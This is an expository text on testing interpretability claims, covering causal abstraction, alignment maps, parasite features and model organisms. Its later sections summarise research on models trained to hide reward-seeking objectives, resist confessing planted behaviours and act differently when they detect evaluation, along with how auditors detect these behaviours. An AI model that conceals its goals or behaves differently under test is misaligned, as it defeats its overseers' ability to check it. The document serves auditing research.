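The rotation in distributed alignment search is an alignment map, like the function that sorted shades into colours for the pecking bird. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, at least for swaps between real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

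- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never discards information about the input.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match each step of the algorithm with a separate group of them.
- The network performs the task correctly.

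Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for language models, although they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

A flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Four sentences give 16 combinations of base and source. In four of these, a sentence is paired with itself, so the swap must leave its activations unchanged. The other 12 are mixtures that the network may never produce on its own. The map can therefore translate each mixture into whatever activations give the predicted verb, so a match with the prediction is not evidence of how the network chooses verbs.

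Philosophers met a similar problem in trying to define when a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a computation. An early proposal required only that the system's states could be mapped to the computation's states so that their steps corresponded. So-called triviality arguments convinced many philosophers that this was too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also require the system and the computation to match under interventions. They illustrate this with a tiny network in which two neurons have equal activations exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so the pair of neurons can stand for the variable "the first two inputs match". But they also see a need to limit which mappings count, because loose limits may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

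### Perfect scores from untrained models

Sutter and colleagues tested whether researchers can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

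The researchers used four open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. For non-linear alignment maps, the researchers trained small invertible networks, which become more flexible with more layers. With these maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

A randomly initialised model has learned nothing, so it cannot contain a mechanism for identifying who received the mango. It also violates the theorem's assumption that the network performs the task. The map fitted anyway, so a perfect score with a flexible map does not prove that a model uses the hypothesised variable.

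The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Simpler maps were more informative. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. This suggests that training put the relevant information into a form that simple functions can use. However, the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so even it may have learned part of the task.

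A second experiment examined where a network represents a variable. A small network received four items and judged whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". With linear maps, the accuracy for two plausible algorithms fell sharply at the third layer, as if the intermediate results were available only earlier. With non-linear maps the fall disappeared, so the apparent location depended on the kind of map. An untrained version of the network reached more than 80% accuracy with the most complex map. But a third algorithm, which copies the first item into its inner variable, stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were still not flexible enough. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it.

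### Linearity as an assumption

Allowing only linear maps would avoid the theorem, which does not cover them, but this restriction assumes something about how networks store information. An identity map, which swaps whole neurons, assumes that each variable has its own neurons, while a linear map assumes that each variable has its own directions. Neither assumption has to be true, since networks compute non-linear functions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly.

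A network could encode number in two neurons that are each 1 or −1, with the noun singular if they have the same sign and plural if they differ. The network could use this code, but swapping along a single direction will fail for some pairs, whichever direction the tester chooses. For example, if the original activations are (1, 1), replacing the second neuron's value with the source's makes the noun plural if the source is (1, −1) but not if it is (−1, 1), although both sources are plural. Replacing both neurons would always work, but that swaps everything the layer contains. A tester who allowed only linear maps might conclude that the network has no variable for number.

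The choice is therefore between missing real variables and finding spurious ones. Pimentel and colleagues had a similar disagreement with Hewitt and Liang about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel is also an author of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which finds no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Its authors lean towards linear storage in the name task, because the linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance, but they say they cannot justify this formally.

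### Swaps through an inactive pathway

Linear maps can also mislead. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an illusion in which a swap has the predicted effect by activating a normally inactive pathway. *Parasite Features* explains that the illusion combines two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but doesn't vary between ordinary inputs.

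A layer with three neurons is enough to produce it. Let the network output "is" when *y* + *z* is positive and "are" when it is negative.

| | *x* (ignored by later layers) | *y* (normally zero) | *z* (number) | *y* + *z* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | is |
| "keys" | −3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | are |
| "key" after a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 | are |

The verb changes as predicted, yet *z*, the only neuron that affects the verb in ordinary use, still has its singular value. The swap turned the difference in *x*, which later layers don't use, into a change in *y*, which is otherwise always zero. This network does have a variable for number, but a tester who trusted the swap would look for it in the wrong place.

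Makelov and colleagues considered such swaps unfaithful because they use activations that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this is not a fault in itself. A network might encode number along a direction that later layers use only in part, and an accurate swap would then change the ignored part too. Satchel Grant and colleagues distinguish between harmless and "pernicious" departures from a network's usual activations. Pernicious departures trigger behaviour that the network's ordinary computation would not. The swap in the table is misleading because of the activity in *y*.

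### Gender and the verb's number

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to two unrelated concepts. English verbs do not change with the subject's gender, so a competent model will follow both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Swapping activations can still make gender appear to control the verb.

A rotation measures the difference between two inputs and changes the base along the same direction. An invertible linear map can use one direction, *w*, for the measurement and another, *v*, for the change:

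h* = h(base) + [w · (h(source) − h(base))] v, where w · v = 1

Suppose that one neuron is 1 for masculine subjects and −1 for feminine ones, and has no effect on the verb. A second neuron gives "is" when positive and "are" when negative. "Man" is then (1, 1) and "woman" is (−1, 1). With *w* = (1, 0.5) and *v* = (0, 2), swapping "woman" into "man" gives

(1, 1) + (−2)(0, 2) = (1, −3)

and the verb becomes "are". Swapping "man" into "woman" gives (−1, 5), and the verb is "is". In both cases the verb follows the gender of the source, although the network never uses gender to choose a verb. With these numbers no rotation can produce a plural verb, but one could if the two genders were further apart.

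*Parasite Features* proves that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs by the first feature, another controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations. Trained networks probably meet these conditions often, because their activations tend to cluster by input features.

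The researchers tested the man/woman case on Pythia-1b, a model that handles both gender and number correctly. They used rotations and a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to just two coordinates. On new sentences, the flexible map made the subject's gender strongly affect the verb's number across the model's layers. Rotations had a weaker, less consistent effect.

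This result would not mislead anyone, because nobody would believe that a model chooses "is" or "are" by gender, but the other case might. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it plausibly has an inner variable for carrying the one. If so, swapping the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not make rotations fit this variable. The more flexible map did fit, and a tester who looked only at its accuracy could have concluded that the model has this variable.

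Three further checks suggest otherwise. First, the researchers moved problems around the two-dimensional space they had found with the map and recorded how the answers changed. One direction separated problems with a carry from those without, but the answer changed along a direction at right angles to it. When they repeated this for subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Second, they deleted the two-dimensional space, and Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they deleted random spaces of the same size. Third, they could use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

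The deletion test is strong evidence but not conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts. The checks also don't show that Llama has no carry, since it might have one in a non-linear form.

Calling a feature parasitic also takes background knowledge. The definition requires the two directions to operate independently in the network, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to define. They can rely on English grammar to judge whether gender and verb number are unrelated, but nobody has an equally clear account of which features are unrelated to a concept like "being tested".

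### Baselines, new inputs and simpler maps

One repair is to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If a map scores 100% on both copies, as the non-linear maps did on the largest Pythia model, the score is no evidence about what the trained model has learned. Researchers have also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to swaps, to test how well a map can fit arbitrary labels. These baselines show when a high score comes from the map's flexibility rather than from what the network has learned. But they assume that a false match is as easy to find in an untrained network, or with arbitrary labels, as in the real test. A parasite feature may pass these checks, because networks acquire neat directions for gender and verb number through training.

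Testing the map on new inputs guards against memorisation. Sutter and colleagues found that their non-linear maps for the name task worked on new sentences but failed when the test sentences contained only names absent from training. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach disputes about which maps to allow. The tester still has to decide how the new inputs should differ from the training data. New sentences alone would not have revealed the problem with names, and the map that linked gender to verb number also worked on new sentences.

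A tester can also report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, instead of choosing one kind. In the name task, this showed a difference between trained and untrained models that the eight-layer map did not show. Interpreting the results still requires assuming that networks store the variables they use in a fairly simple form, and parasite features show that even a simple map can be wrong.

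Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study representations in which each concept has its own group of coordinates, or block. They find that rearranging the coordinates, or changing them in any reversible way within a block, preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks, as long as the tester tracks which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction but may preserve others.

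They give an example with two concepts, each a single coordinate that is 0 or 1. Suppose someone replaces the first coordinate with one that is 1 when the two original coordinates differ and 0 when they match. To set the first concept to 0, a tester must now copy the second coordinate into the first, so the right intervention depends on the other concept's current value. The theorem means researchers need not agree on the coordinates inside a block. But it assumes someone has already matched the blocks with the concepts, which is the step at issue in the circularity objection.

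### Checking what else changes

A swap should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. RAVEL, a benchmark that tests for this, includes questions about attributes of cities, such as language, country, continent and time zone. A good swap of "language" gives the base city the source city's language and leaves its other attributes unchanged. Checking those other attributes can expose a swap that changes too much, such as one that replaces all the activations at a word.

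In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a map to transfer a city's language while preserving its other attributes, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 14.3%. When they looked for groups of cities within which swaps worked reliably, they found one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of about 98%. Those high accuracies are weak evidence that the map had found the variable, because when both cities are English-speaking, the simple model predicts no change, and a swap that did nothing would be counted as correct.

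The check assumes that the tester knows which attributes are unrelated. Changing Paris's language to Spanish while keeping it in France raises the same problem as sending Greg to Howard University. In each case, the two attributes usually go together, and someone has to decide whether the network should treat them as separate.

### Sorting inputs by where swaps work

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the same circuit (the part of a network that performs a task) can match several algorithms, and vice versa. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes this relationship as many-to-many. This differs from a parasite feature because each match may pass every test equally well.

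More detailed swaps can sometimes narrow the choice. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute a formula from three true/false conditions, *A*, *B* and *C*. "(*A* and *B*) or *C*" always gives the same answer as "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)", so it was impossible to tell from the model's answers which formula it was computing.

The researchers began with a single variable, the final answer. Swapping it at one early position in the network gave an accuracy of about 78%, which could mean either a noisy match or a wrong hypothesis. They then drew a graph with a point for each input and joined two inputs if swaps between them worked in both directions. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "*A* and *B*" was true. Swaps almost always worked within each group but often failed between the groups.

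We would expect this if the position held only *C*. When "*A* and *B*" is false, the answer is the same as *C*, so swapping *C* looks like swapping the answer. Each condition was true half the time. If the source's *C* is true, the swap always gives the source's answer. If it is false, the swap does so only when "*A* and *B*" has the same value in both inputs, which happens in 10 of 16 cases. The expected accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ × 10/16, or about 81%, close to the 78% they measured. By repeating the procedure, they found separate variables for "*A* and *B*" and for *A*, and they concluded that the model computes "(*A* and *B*) or *C*".

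They also applied the method to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had to find a fact in a list of ten similar statements. The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right statement and then retrieves the answer from it. Position swaps worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier that used the model's activations could predict which new inputs belonged to this group, and swaps between those inputs were 98% accurate, so the boundary was not specific to the original sample.

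Sorting the inputs this way lets the tester replace a mediocre average with a claim about where a hypothesis holds. However, swaps will naturally work on inputs that were selected because swaps work on them, so testing on new inputs is essential. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on how the tester has already described the task and the candidate variables. The method seems unlikely to detect a parasite feature that works on every input, since all the inputs would fall into one group where swaps work.

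### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva compare two models directly, so they don't need to propose a variable. They make variants of each model by altering components that earlier studies found irrelevant to the task, assuming that the variants still use the same algorithm. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The two models score 0 if the model's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the models are indistinguishable. The score worked well on small networks built to use known algorithms.

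On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits to complete these sentences. Some pairs from different families were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

The tester doesn't have to decide in advance what the algorithm is, so the circularity objection applies less to this part of the test. But the tester still chooses the sentences and relies on earlier interventions to identify the irrelevant components. The comparison of activations is linear, so it also assumes that models with the same algorithm arrange their activations in linearly related ways. A high score shows only that two models work alike, not whether either has a variable for who gave the mango.

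## Checking the methods on models with a planted property

When a probe or a swap gives a surprising result, researchers usually have no known answer to check it against. For example, nobody has independent evidence of whether Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for carrying the one. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a known property and then testing whether a method finds it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

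Testing a method on a model organism, which is trained to have a chosen property, removes one source of circularity. In an ordinary test, the tester's division of the inputs both shapes the experiment and sets the standard for judging the result. With a model organism, the training fixes the answer before anyone runs the test, so a method can be shown to be plainly wrong. But the value of the check depends on the training having planted the property the researchers intended, and on methods that find planted properties also working on properties that nobody planted.

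### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tried this with human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like each answer. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than just a list of habits. Further training taught it to conceal this objective.

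Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing what its objective was. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed to find it. The successful teams searched the training data, provoked revealing responses from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret.

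The experiment shows that investigators can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access matters, because only one team lacked the weights and the data, and the teams also had different members. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited, and there might be no such documents to find if an objective emerged by accident.

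### Fourteen behaviours, each planted four ways

Human teams can search a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore had an AI agent investigate 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

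The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two ways of discouraging confession. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, either by showing them evasive answers alone or by penalising confessions as well. The investigator could chat with a model and use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

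| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated sampling of messages that the model writes as the user | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling, which supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful tools reads activations. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to examine, which were trained only on documents and evasive answers. On models whose training also penalised confessions, these tools did worse on average than ordinary chat.

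These are detection rates, and the scoring does not penalise false alarms. An investigator with one right guess and nine wrong ones gets full credit. False alarms occurred because models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Measuring a false-alarm rate would require running the same search on models with nothing planted. Even that would be hard to score because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, the original Llama may have undesirable quirks of its own.

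The way a behaviour was planted mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Accidental properties don't arise through any of these training methods, so neither figure predicts how often an investigator would find one.

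Some of the successes also depended on traces of the training. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found it through chat, but when it could make the models write messages as the user, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in their training. The investigator learned from these messages whom the training conversations were about, then worked out the behaviour by asking further questions.

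In a 2025 paper, Julian Minder and colleagues found a similar trace in activations. Training a model on a narrow subject changed a small, readable part of its representations. A planted property may therefore be easier to find than one that develops gradually from varied data.

### Type hints during evaluations

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Marks, Tim Hua, Andrew Qin and Neel Nanda planted a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. They first trained the model on documents saying that it writes type hints in Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes that state what kind of data a variable holds. The documents also said that any contact with a certain fictional evaluation company meant the model was being tested. A second stage of training reinforced the use of type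 hints in evaluations.

To suppress the behaviour, the researchers computed a direction in the model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts that contrast a real user with an AI evaluator. When they pushed the activations towards the deployment (real user) side, the model wrote fewer type hints, even when the prompt mentioned the evaluation company. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* later used the same 16 pairs on six open models.

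An important control was computing the direction from the original model, before it had learned anything about type hints, so the direction cannot be a trace of the planted behaviour. Type hints also have no ordinary connection with whether the model is dealing with a user or an evaluator, so the effect is hard to explain unless the direction changes something that the planted rule depends on. This is better evidence than if the model had only talked more about tests.

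However, the documents told the model exactly which company signals a test. The experiment shows that the direction can weaken the response to a cue the researchers supplied. A model that recognises tests by its own cues might represent tests differently.

### Markers for a concept

*Concept poisoning* detects a concept from a model's behaviour without asking the model about it. Researchers train the model to associate an arbitrary marker, such as a meaningless word, with the concept. They then give it new inputs and measure the probability that its reply starts with the marker. A model that has learned to lie about its intentions may still reveal them through the marker.

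The researchers first tested their technique on a planted property. They trained a model to answer rudely whenever a trigger word appeared, then taught it to write "TT" before its reply if a text it was *reading* was rude, whatever the task. When the trigger appeared in a new question, the probability of "TT" rose before the model had written anything rude, and the marker predicted rude answers with an AUROC of 0.787. In a second model, which had learned to associate "TT" with excessive enthusiasm instead, the trigger did not make "TT" more likely, so the marker was probably not just a sign of an unusual tone.

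The markers for evaluation awareness were "esk" for evaluation and "elm" for deployment. The researchers avoided training on examples of benchmark questions and user requests, because that would have taught the model their own view of the difference. The training texts discussed evaluation and deployment only as ideas, so the model had to apply the markers to actual prompts itself.

But the researchers still needed labels to check the result, and they labelled each dataset using their own judgement. After they adjusted the threshold, the markers agreed with these labels about 65% of the time. They disagreed most clearly on a set of role-playing prompts, for which the model's answers were also uncertain when it was asked directly. Either the markers or the labels were wrong about these prompts. The training had also made the model more likely to suspect tests, so the method changed the property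 it was supposed to measure.

### Checking what the training planted

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, wanted to study models that recognise a test without mentioning it, and used a marker to supply the missing labels. They cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

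Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign "§" to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its written reasoning but to keep using the sign. If the training worked, each "§" labels a prompt that the model recognised as a test.

The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign. In every column, the prompt tells the model that it belongs to the fictional family. The last two columns show the effect of shifting the activations along the direction from Hua's 16 pairs.

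| Prompts | No further information | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is deployed | Told it is not an evaluation | Pushed towards evaluation | Pushed towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2.8 | 51.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 1.3 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
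| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

A statement that there is no evaluation almost eliminates the sign, so the sign is not just a response to the format of exam questions. But it does not cover everything that people call evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues compared it with the original Qwen model's remarks about the same prompts. The sign correlated at 0.42 with remarks that a prompt looked like a test question, and at −0.09 with remarks that someone intended to evaluate the model. The original model made the second kind of remark mostly about safety tests, where the trained model used the sign less often.

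The training examples may be part of the reason. For the second stage, the researchers kept only benchmark items that had received the sign and WildChat conversations that had not. This sensibly discarded doubtful examples, but it reinforced the sign where the model's sorting matched the researchers'. The model may have learned to use "§" for prompts that resemble benchmark questions and prompts that mention an evaluation, which is a narrower rule than "whenever I believe I am being evaluated".

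They then tested whether existing methods could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every method from the original Qwen, which had not learned what the sign means, and scored it on four sets of prompts. Of ten probes, the best had a median AUROC of 0.661. The best of 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words reached 0.717. A network trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because each is the best of several results.

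The probe built from Hua's 16 pairs had a median AUROC of 0.485, which is no better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.931 on one benchmark, BBH, but every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The table shows that pushing the activations along the probe's direction still clearly changed how often the sign appeared. A direction can therefore affect a behaviour without explaining why the behaviour occurs on some ordinary prompts and not on others.

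Donnelly and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot yet reliably detect unspoken awareness of tests, even in a model that relies on conspicuous cues. If planted properties are usually easier to find, failing to find one counts against a method more than finding one counts in its favour. But their conclusion holds only if the sign is a good label for that awareness. A probe that detected a broader sense of being tested would score poorly if the sign marked only exam-like prompts. They validated the sign by checking that it appeared on benchmarks, correlated with the original model's remarks and responded to statements about evaluation. These checks are themselves behavioural tests of whether a model has the category, so the circularity objection applies to them too.

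Sheshadri and colleagues also used the models' behaviour to check that the planting had worked. They generated 50 scenarios for each model to bring out its planted behaviour, and another language model scored the responses from 0 to 10. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. These scores are enough to support a claim that a model flatters people. For the behaviour described as "secretly wants user to become attached", they show that the model steers conversations towards emotional connection, but not that it wants anything.

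### Systems with known mechanisms

Researchers who build a mechanism themselves don't have to rely on behaviour to judge whether the property was planted. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, including a gas of moving particles, a population of predators and prey, an early microprocessor, and a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) whose weights a compiler produced from a short program. For each system, they wrote down the correct simple model and alignment map, then altered the system, the model or the map so that the explanation became wrong. They used these pairs of correct and incorrect explanations to test more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid.

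Measures based on matching outputs, statistical similarity or probe accuracy did not reliably distinguish the right explanations from the wrong ones. Measures based on interventions did much better, but not all were good enough. Interchange intervention accuracy detected deliberately subtle errors in only two of six experiments. It compares the final outputs of the simple model and the system, so it can miss errors in the intermediate steps.

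A measure can also fail because it never tests the parts an explanation leaves out. Suppose a circuit copies input *A* when a switch *B* is off and reverses it when *B* is on, and *B* is off in every ordinary run. The explanation "the output copies *A*" will pass any number of swaps between ordinary runs and fail only when someone turns *B* on.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that includes such interventions, the causal abstraction error. It takes the two routes to a prediction described for the pecking bird and averages the distance *D* between their results:

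error = average of *D*(simple model's prediction, translated result from the real system)

The average covers interventions on the variables in the explanation and random changes to the parts the explanation treats as irrelevant. This measure detected all six errors, but only four without the random changes. For most systems, 30 interventions were enough to tell a right explanation from a wrong one almost every time.

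The researchers designed both the measure and the errors it had to catch, and they suggest blind evaluations for future versions. The test also supplied an alignment map for each measure, but someone studying a language model has to find one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass, as one would expect from the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps. A good score on the compiled transformer shows that researchers can use a measure to recognise a mechanism when they already have the right description of it, but finding that description is harder in a network that learned its own mechanism.

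The transformer experiment also showed that rarer errors take more interventions to detect. The program ranked the numbers in a list, and the false explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a list of 15 different numbers in random order, the chance of this is 1 in 15. As the lists grew longer, the number of interventions needed to detect the error rose in proportion to their length. In general, an explanation that is wrong on a fraction *p* of inputs takes on the order of 1/*p* interventions to expose, however large the network is.

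### Categories that almost never appear in a test

The same arithmetic limits behavioural testing of any kind. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers two models that respond identically except to inputs in one hidden category, where one of them behaves unsafely. If a fraction ε of test inputs belongs to the category, the probability that *m* independently chosen inputs all miss it is

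(1 − ε)^*m*

If none of the test inputs belong to the category, the two models produce the same results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart. When the category makes up a fraction ε = 0.001 of inputs, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly sampled inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one member.

The category may be much more common in actual use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Let δ be the category's share of inputs in use, and let *L* be the difference in average harm between inputs inside and outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For at least one of the two models, any estimate of the risk in use will have an average error of at least

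(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

Suppose the category makes up 20% of inputs in use but only one in 10,000 test inputs, and *L* is 1. After 1,000 test inputs, there is a 90% chance that none of them belonged to the category, and the bound is about 0.045. The unsafe model's actual risk is 0.2 higher than the safe model's.

Choosing inputs well helps only if the tester has some idea of what the category is. Sheshadri and colleagues could write scenarios that brought out excessive praise for Anthropic researchers because they had planted that behavior. Their investigator didn't know which users to imitate and rarely found the behavior through chat alone. Srivastava also constructs a case in which the category depends on a secret key, and no feasible search will find a member without it. These worst cases do not show that ordinary training produces such models. A natural category might also have small effects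 on other inputs, which would give a tester clues.

As a remedy, Srivastava suggests applying a probe to the model's activations on inputs from actual use. Even an imperfect probe can reveal how common the category is, provided that its error rates are known. If *q* is the fraction of inputs that the probe flags, the category's share is

*p* = (*q* − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

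Suppose a probe flags 14% of inputs, detects 90% of the category's members and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. The estimated share of inputs in the category is then (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. If the false-alarm rate is really 14%, the estimate falls to zero. To measure these rates, the tester must already know which inputs the model places in the category. A model organism can supply such inputs for a planted category, but the probe's error rates may differ in a model that developed the category by itself.

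## When a test that presupposes its target can still give evidence

Whether a presupposition ruins a test's evidence depends on how the tester uses that presupposition. Other sciences have also lacked a standard to check their instruments against. For example, people learned to measure temperature even though the first thermometers could not be compared with a correct one.

### Three uses of a hypothesis

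A tester can use a hypothesis to build the inputs and still test it, as long as the hypothesis doesn't also determine the result. For example, to find out whether a model's verbs agree with the right noun, a linguist uses the agreement rule to write sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun nearby. The rule determines the sentences but not which verb the model prefers, so the prediction can fail. A prediction of this kind did fail in the first study of parasitic gaps, where all seven models preferred the wrong word.

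The design does have to allow either outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes a detector that physicists had set to record only collisions that produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Weak neutral currents, an effect some theories predicted, produce no muon, so the detector could not detect them until the physicists changed the setting.

Using the hypothesis to decide whether the test worked is viciously circular. If the linguist discards every sentence pair that the model fails, assuming the pair must have been badly written, the remaining pairs will support the rule whatever the model has learned. Einstein and de Haas did something milder when they measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for errors once their value agreed with their theoretical model. Other physicists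 repeated the measurement many times and settled on a different value.

A tester may also assume that the list of possible confounds is complete. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued that they had ruled out lightning, dust, interaction with Saturn's environment and data transmission faults. A fifth explanation would have undermined their conclusion. But this is an ordinary inductive risk, because anyone can add an explanation to the list and test it without first accepting the conclusion.

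Suppose a tester is unsure what a model sorts prompts by. The second column gives the probability the tester assigns to each possibility before the test, and the third gives the chance of a positive result if that possibility is true. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the two and rescaling the products to add up to 100% gives the probability of each possibility after a positive result.

| The model sorts prompts by | Before the test | Chance of a positive result | After a positive result |
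|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they are tests | 30% | 90% | 54% |
| An unlisted feature that accompanies tests | 20% | 90% | 36% |
| Neither | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The result raises the probability of the hypothesis from 30% to 54%, even though the tester built the inputs from that hypothesis. It doesn't change the odds between the hypothesis and the unlisted feature, which stay at 3 to 2. If the tester discards unfavourable results, a positive result becomes equally likely in every row, and the probabilities don't change.

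By the same arithmetic, if failing a contrast set would be evidence against a hypothesis, passing it must be some evidence for the hypothesis, though it can't prove that the category applies. The probability before a test is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Here the two results are equally likely, and a negative one would lower the hypothesis's probability to 6%, so a positive one has to raise it to 54%.

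Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, criticises the related rule that behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability in an AI system only if there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as a connection between the system's words and things in the world. Some scientists adopt this rule because they worry that people attribute minds too readily. When Rushing states it in terms of probabilities, it absurdly implies that *failing* a task is evidence that the system has the theoretically relevant feature. He recommends letting behaviour change the theory as well.

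### Good instruments and right results

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argued in 1985 that scientists often cannot avoid the vicious kind of circle. To know whether a result is correct, they need to know whether the instrument is good, which they can judge only by whether it gives correct results. He called this the *experimenters' regress*. In his view, scientists escape it through negotiation, influenced partly by their careers and interests, rather than by applying rules of evidence.

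His main example is the search for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. Since nobody knew what a working detector should find, the other experiments could have found nothing because their detectors were faulty.

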